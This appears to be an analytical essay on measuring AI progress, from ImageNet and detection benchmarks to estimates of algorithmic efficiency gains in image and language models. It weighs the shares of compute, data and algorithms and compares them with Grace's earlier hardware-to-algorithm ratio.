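The ImageNet contest ran until 2017. The table gives the winning top-5 error among entries that used only the contest's own training data.

| Year | Top-5 error | Errors removed since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 47% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 25% |

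Researchers then turned to a harder measure, how often a program's first guess is right. AlexNet's best combination of networks was right about 63% of the time, and by 2022 the best systems reached 91%. Researchers who rechecked ImageNet's test labels in 2021 estimated that about 6% were wrong, so some of the remaining errors are due to the labels. The benchmark is now little help in judging which of the leading systems is better.

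At the 2012 ImageNet workshop, researchers argued over whether AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC. Girshick and colleagues showed that it did, in a paper that first appeared in November 2013, three months after Grace's report. Their system, R-CNN, picks out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object and passes each through a network like AlexNet. PASCAL VOC had too few pictures to train such a network, so Girshick's team trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it for detection.

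On the 2010 PASCAL pictures, R-CNN scored 53.7%. An older system that started from the same candidate regions scored 35.1%, and the previous leader scored 40.4%. On the 2012 pictures, R-CNN scored 53.3%, and Codesota's *Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012* lists a score of 74.9% by December 2015. Detection scores rose from about 41% to 75% in three years, after barely changing for a period before that.

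Face recognition plateaued only after the last point on Grace's chart. According to Biometric Update, the four groups that took part in NIST's tests in both 2010 and 2013 improved by only 10–30%. These tests involved searching a large database for a person's photograph, which is harder than comparing two pictures, so the figures don't continue the earlier series. Then developers adopted convolutional networks. Machine Design reported that NIST tested 127 programs in 2018 and found that the technology had become 20 times better at such searches. The best programs' failure rate had fallen from about 4% in 2014 to 0.2%.

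### A jump or a steady trend?

Grace's abstract describes improvements in algorithms as incremental, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". In her conclusions she names only chess, Go and factoring as making fairly consistent progress over a few years, but a reader of the abstract would not have expected a jump like AlexNet's in 2012.

The 2012 result can be read as a clear break from earlier progress. The winning error rate fell about four times as much as it had in 2011, measured either in percentage points or by the share of errors removed. At the 2011 pace, the improvement would have taken about four years by the first measure and five by the second. The runner-up in 2012 did no better than the 2011 winner, which suggests that the older methods had little room left to improve. However, AI Impacts, which looks for advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress,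 did not count AlexNet as one.

Sarah Constantin instead read her corrected ImageNet chart as a steady trend with a step in it. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line from the 2010 result to the 2016 result has the error rate falling by 31% a year. The line gives 13% for 2012, so AlexNet was slightly worse than the trend. The 2011 winner was further from it, with an error rate of 26% where the line gives 19%.

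But the slope of that line comes almost entirely from the deep learning years. The contest began in 2010, so there is only one yearly change before AlexNet, and it was small. One change cannot establish a trend, but together with the stalled detection scores it suggests that progress was slower before 2012. The table also shows that the error rate fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015 than in 2012. The evidence fits a lasting increase in pace better than either a single leap or an unbroken trend. Progress in detection and face recognition sped up later, as researchers applied the same kind of network to each task.

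Krizhevsky's team did not stay ahead for long, although Grace had worried that a jump could give one group a lead. The team published its code, and a different group won in 2013. By then most of the teams in ImageNet's new detection contest were using convolutional networks. Girshick's group built R-CNN with a free copy of AlexNet that was only about two points less accurate than the original.

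## The shares of algorithms, computing power and data, which the report did not measure

From 2012 to 2017 the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 16.4% to 2.3%. Researchers designed better networks, but they also trained them with much more computing power, and the winning scores reflect both changes. The same problem affects the speech and translation scores. A lower error rate could come from a better method, a longer training run or a larger collection of examples, and separating these effects requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Grace reprinted a few charts that did this for the amount of training data, but none that did it for computing power. The approach she used for chess would soon have given badly wrong answers in machine learning.

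### Subtracting hardware progress

For chess and Go, Grace subtracted the effect of hardware by assuming that it improved at a roughly known rate. This works well enough for a chess program on a single computer, but after 2012 AI developers also bought more and more chips and ran them for longer.

If hardware doubles in power every two years, it improves 8-fold in six years. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grew much faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 4.1× a year for notable models, or about 4,750× in six years. The method would remove only the 8× and count the remaining factor of nearly 600 as better software, although most of it came from higher spending.

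The mistake would have been worse for the largest training runs. Hernandez and Brown put the growth in compute for these runs at 300,000× between 2012 and 2018, and estimated that better algorithms made each operation worth 25 times as much. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of 7.5 million×. Anyone who knew only this total and divided it by 8 to account for hardware would have credited software with a gain of about 940,000×.

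### Less computing for the same accuracy

Hernandez and Brown avoided the problem by holding performance fixed. They took open-source versions of networks published after AlexNet, trained each from scratch, and counted the operations it needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best network needed 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet. It made 1/22 as many passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, under which chip performance doubles every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement.

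The 44× figure depends on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the pictures, and if training had ended there, the gain would have been 30×. The accuracy target matters even more. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, the compute needed to label 60% of pictures correctly on the first guess halved about every eight months, while for 88% it halved in less than a month. Older methods would need enormous amounts of compute to reach the harder target, if they could reach it at all, so nearly all the progress there looks algorithmic.

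Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred image recognition networks. It predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. They attributed to algorithms any improvement over the years that compute and data did not explain. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

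Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for the gains between pairs of well-known networks. The split depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged over all possible orders. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and better algorithms add 8 points if they come first but only 4 if extra compute has already added 16. Averaging gives algorithms 6 of the 20 points, or 30%. Even on a single benchmark, the share of algorithms varied with the networks compared, ranging from 71%, between AlexNet and a 2016 network called ResNeXt-101, to 25%, between ResNeXt-101 and a later one trained on far more pictures.

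### The 22,000-fold gain in language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took a similar approach to programs that predict the next word of a text. Using results for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This adds up to a gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. (Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure for 2012–2023.) Even so, they attributed more of the improvement to larger models and more data (60–95%) than to algorithms (5–40%).

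Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving directly. Ho and colleagues pointed out that no comparison in their data showed a saving half that large, and that newer models tend to have both newer algorithms and more compute, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. The researcher Parker Whitfill has since argued that this kind of bias could have inflated the estimate about tenfold. Ho and colleagues' method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text.

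### Looking for the inventions responsible

If language models did become thousands of times more efficient, it should be possible to find the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them by taking a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replacing one modern part at a time with an older one. They measured how much more training compute each altered network needed to predict text as well as the original. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is the modern part's compute-equivalent gain.

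The gains were modest. The largest, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better procedure for adjusting the network during training gave 1.67×, a better way of representing word order gave 1.44×, and the other changes gave less.

The team also could not simply multiply these factors together. Multiplying them, including the step from an older type of network to the Transformer, predicted a combined gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare replacing a single part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one by one can therefore exaggerate what each contributed. Even after the team added other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better data, the total reached only about 76×, leaving a gap of about 290× unexplained.

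They found most of the missing gain by training networks of different sizes. They compared the Transformer with an older type, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text in order and carries a running memory forward. For both types, the avoidable part of the prediction error shrank in proportion to *C*^(−α), where *C* is the training compute. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's avoidable error fell proportionally faster as compute increased.

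The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with scale. When a Transformer matches an LSTM trained with compute *C*, it uses less compute by a factor proportional to *C* raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. This factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments it was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. Most other changes were not scale-dependent in this way. When the team undid four later refinements of the Transformer at once, its scaling exponent hardly changed.

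The second scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divide their compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size. In 2022 the developers of the Chinchilla model showed that size and text should grow at the same rate. The two recommendations differ more as compute budgets rise, so large models gain most from the correction. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the first recommendation and then the second.

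They then extended all these results to a typical budget of 2023, about 10²² operations:

| Change | Extrapolated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7× |
| All improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000× is 6.5 times the total. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the gain from all the changes together might be only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives in ten years. The largest developers have seen algorithms improve far faster than hardware.

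### Progress relative to what?

A scale-dependent improvement also makes the rate of progress depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains a new model every year with the same method and ever more compute. The model is a mixture of experts, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. Its compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but is a constant 2× compared with an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress by that second comparison is zero.

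The question that prompted Grace's report was how fast AI systems could improve their own software. The 63% a year comes entirely from the growing compute budget, so a system with a fixed number of chips would get none of it.

The total is much less certain than the pattern. The largest networks in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the amount of computation assumed for 2023 is more than 10,000 times what the team used on any of them. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests. Researchers have also put much less work into scaling LSTMs than Transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The team ran no experiments on training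 data and left data out of the 3,360×.

### Better data

Anson Ho returned to the subject in February 2026, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. His best guess was now that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold every year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and thought his guess might change from day to day.

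He also doubted that algorithms alone could explain such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model should be about a million times as efficient, but their designs are not that different. Ho thought scale dependence explained part of the gain, and cited an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which had a larger extrapolated total. He thought better data explained much of the rest. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now spend billions of dollars selecting and rewriting text for the tasks they care about.

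They can also train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the large model, so part of the saving from this method comes from not counting that compute.

Ho took much of this argument from Beren Millidge. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge complains that forecasters label whatever progress compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". That label is misleading if the remainder is mostly better data, and Grace's subtraction has the same weakness.

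Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran the missing experiment. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the recipes on the different collections, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0× and the newest recipe 3.7×. Using both gave about 15×, based on the paper's joint rate of 1.57× a year, which is less than the 44× expected from multiplying the two gains.

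Small models may benefit more than large ones from careful selection of text, because they have less room for useless material. Patel and Han also point out that many inventions in model design save little compute but make it possible to train very large models. So their result is good evidence that data mattered more at small scale, but weak evidence about the largest models.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), measured progress with the training data held fixed. He used records from a public competition in which entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible, always on the same text and to the same level of performance. Combined with GPT-2's release in 2019, the records imply a gain of about 1.6× a year.

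He was sceptical that most progress comes from improvements in data. A 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2 needed about a tenth as much training text as the original. But OpenAI had probably trained the original on a small collection many times over, so part of the saving came from using a larger collection once. Gundlach suspected that better text in itself had contributed a factor of 2–4.

Estimates of 1.6× a year and 10× a year can both be right, because the first excludes better data, larger scale and post-training. Similar figures can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3–4× a year, but two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one, so the third does not confirm the other two.

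### Grace's ratio applied to machine learning

These measurements can be used to calculate for machine learning the ratio that Grace reported elsewhere, where gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. Because the gains multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms. On this scale, a ratio of 100% means that the two factors are equal, and 50% means that the algorithmic factor is the square root of the hardware factor.

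In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that algorithmic progress shared by the whole field contributed a factor of 7.5, while the training compute of the best model rose nearly 5,000×.

| Source of the algorithmic gain | Gain | Compared with | Ratio of logarithms |
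|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | 44× | Moore's law, 11× | 158% |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2018 | 25× | Largest training runs, 300,000× | 26% |
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000× | Training compute, 10,000,000× | 62% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 20× | Moore's law over ten years, 32× | 86% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 7.5× | Best models' training compute, 5,000× | 24% |

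Two of the five ratios fall within Grace's range, but they use different comparisons. The 86% compares algorithms with better chips, as Grace did. The 62% compares them with all the growth in training compute, most of which came from spending more. Comparing the 22,000× with the 32× from Moore's law instead gives 289%. Hernandez and Brown's results give 158% or 26% for much the same algorithmic progress, depending on the comparison.

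The inputs are uncertain too. The 62% uses Gundlach and colleagues' figure of seven orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues put the growth at six, which would make it 72%. Moore's law is also only a stand-in for hardware progress. Gundlach calculates that the cost of an operation on rented AI chips fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, roughly twice what a doubling every two years would give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of 5× a year for training compute and 2–6× for algorithmic efficiency, which works out at 43–111%. That is close to Grace's range, but it again counts spending along with hardware. Her ratio can therefore appear to hold or fail for machine learning, depending on which comparison is chosen.

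### Research effort

None of these ratios accounts for the effort behind the gains. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces, but she found effort harder to measure than results and collected mostly results. She assumed that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over a few years, which was not true of deep learning. Hernandez and Brown cited figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought the extra money was probably important in sustaining progress. If so, a steady rate of improvement per year would mean a falling rate per dollar, though investment in startups is a crude measure of research on training efficiency.

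The missing quantity is close to the one Grace needed to assess the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In his model, AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating their own progress only if this number is above one and the share of research tasks they can do grows quickly enough. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, for which the available estimates differ tenfold.

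### Breadth

Grace expected narrow measures to overstate the progress people care about, but Hernandez and Brown thought their own measure understated it. Their measurements could only start with AlexNet, so the 44× excludes any efficiency gain AlexNet itself made over earlier methods. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains anyone can observe.

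The 1,000× figure is a guess, but the measurements do have a gap. Grace's concern is also compatible with theirs, since a speech recogniser can do worse in a noisy room than its scores suggest while other programs gain abilities that no benchmark yet covers. No compute-equivalent gain can be reported for answering questions about a short story, the task Davis had thought implausible, because no program of 2012 could do it with any amount of computing that anyone had tried.
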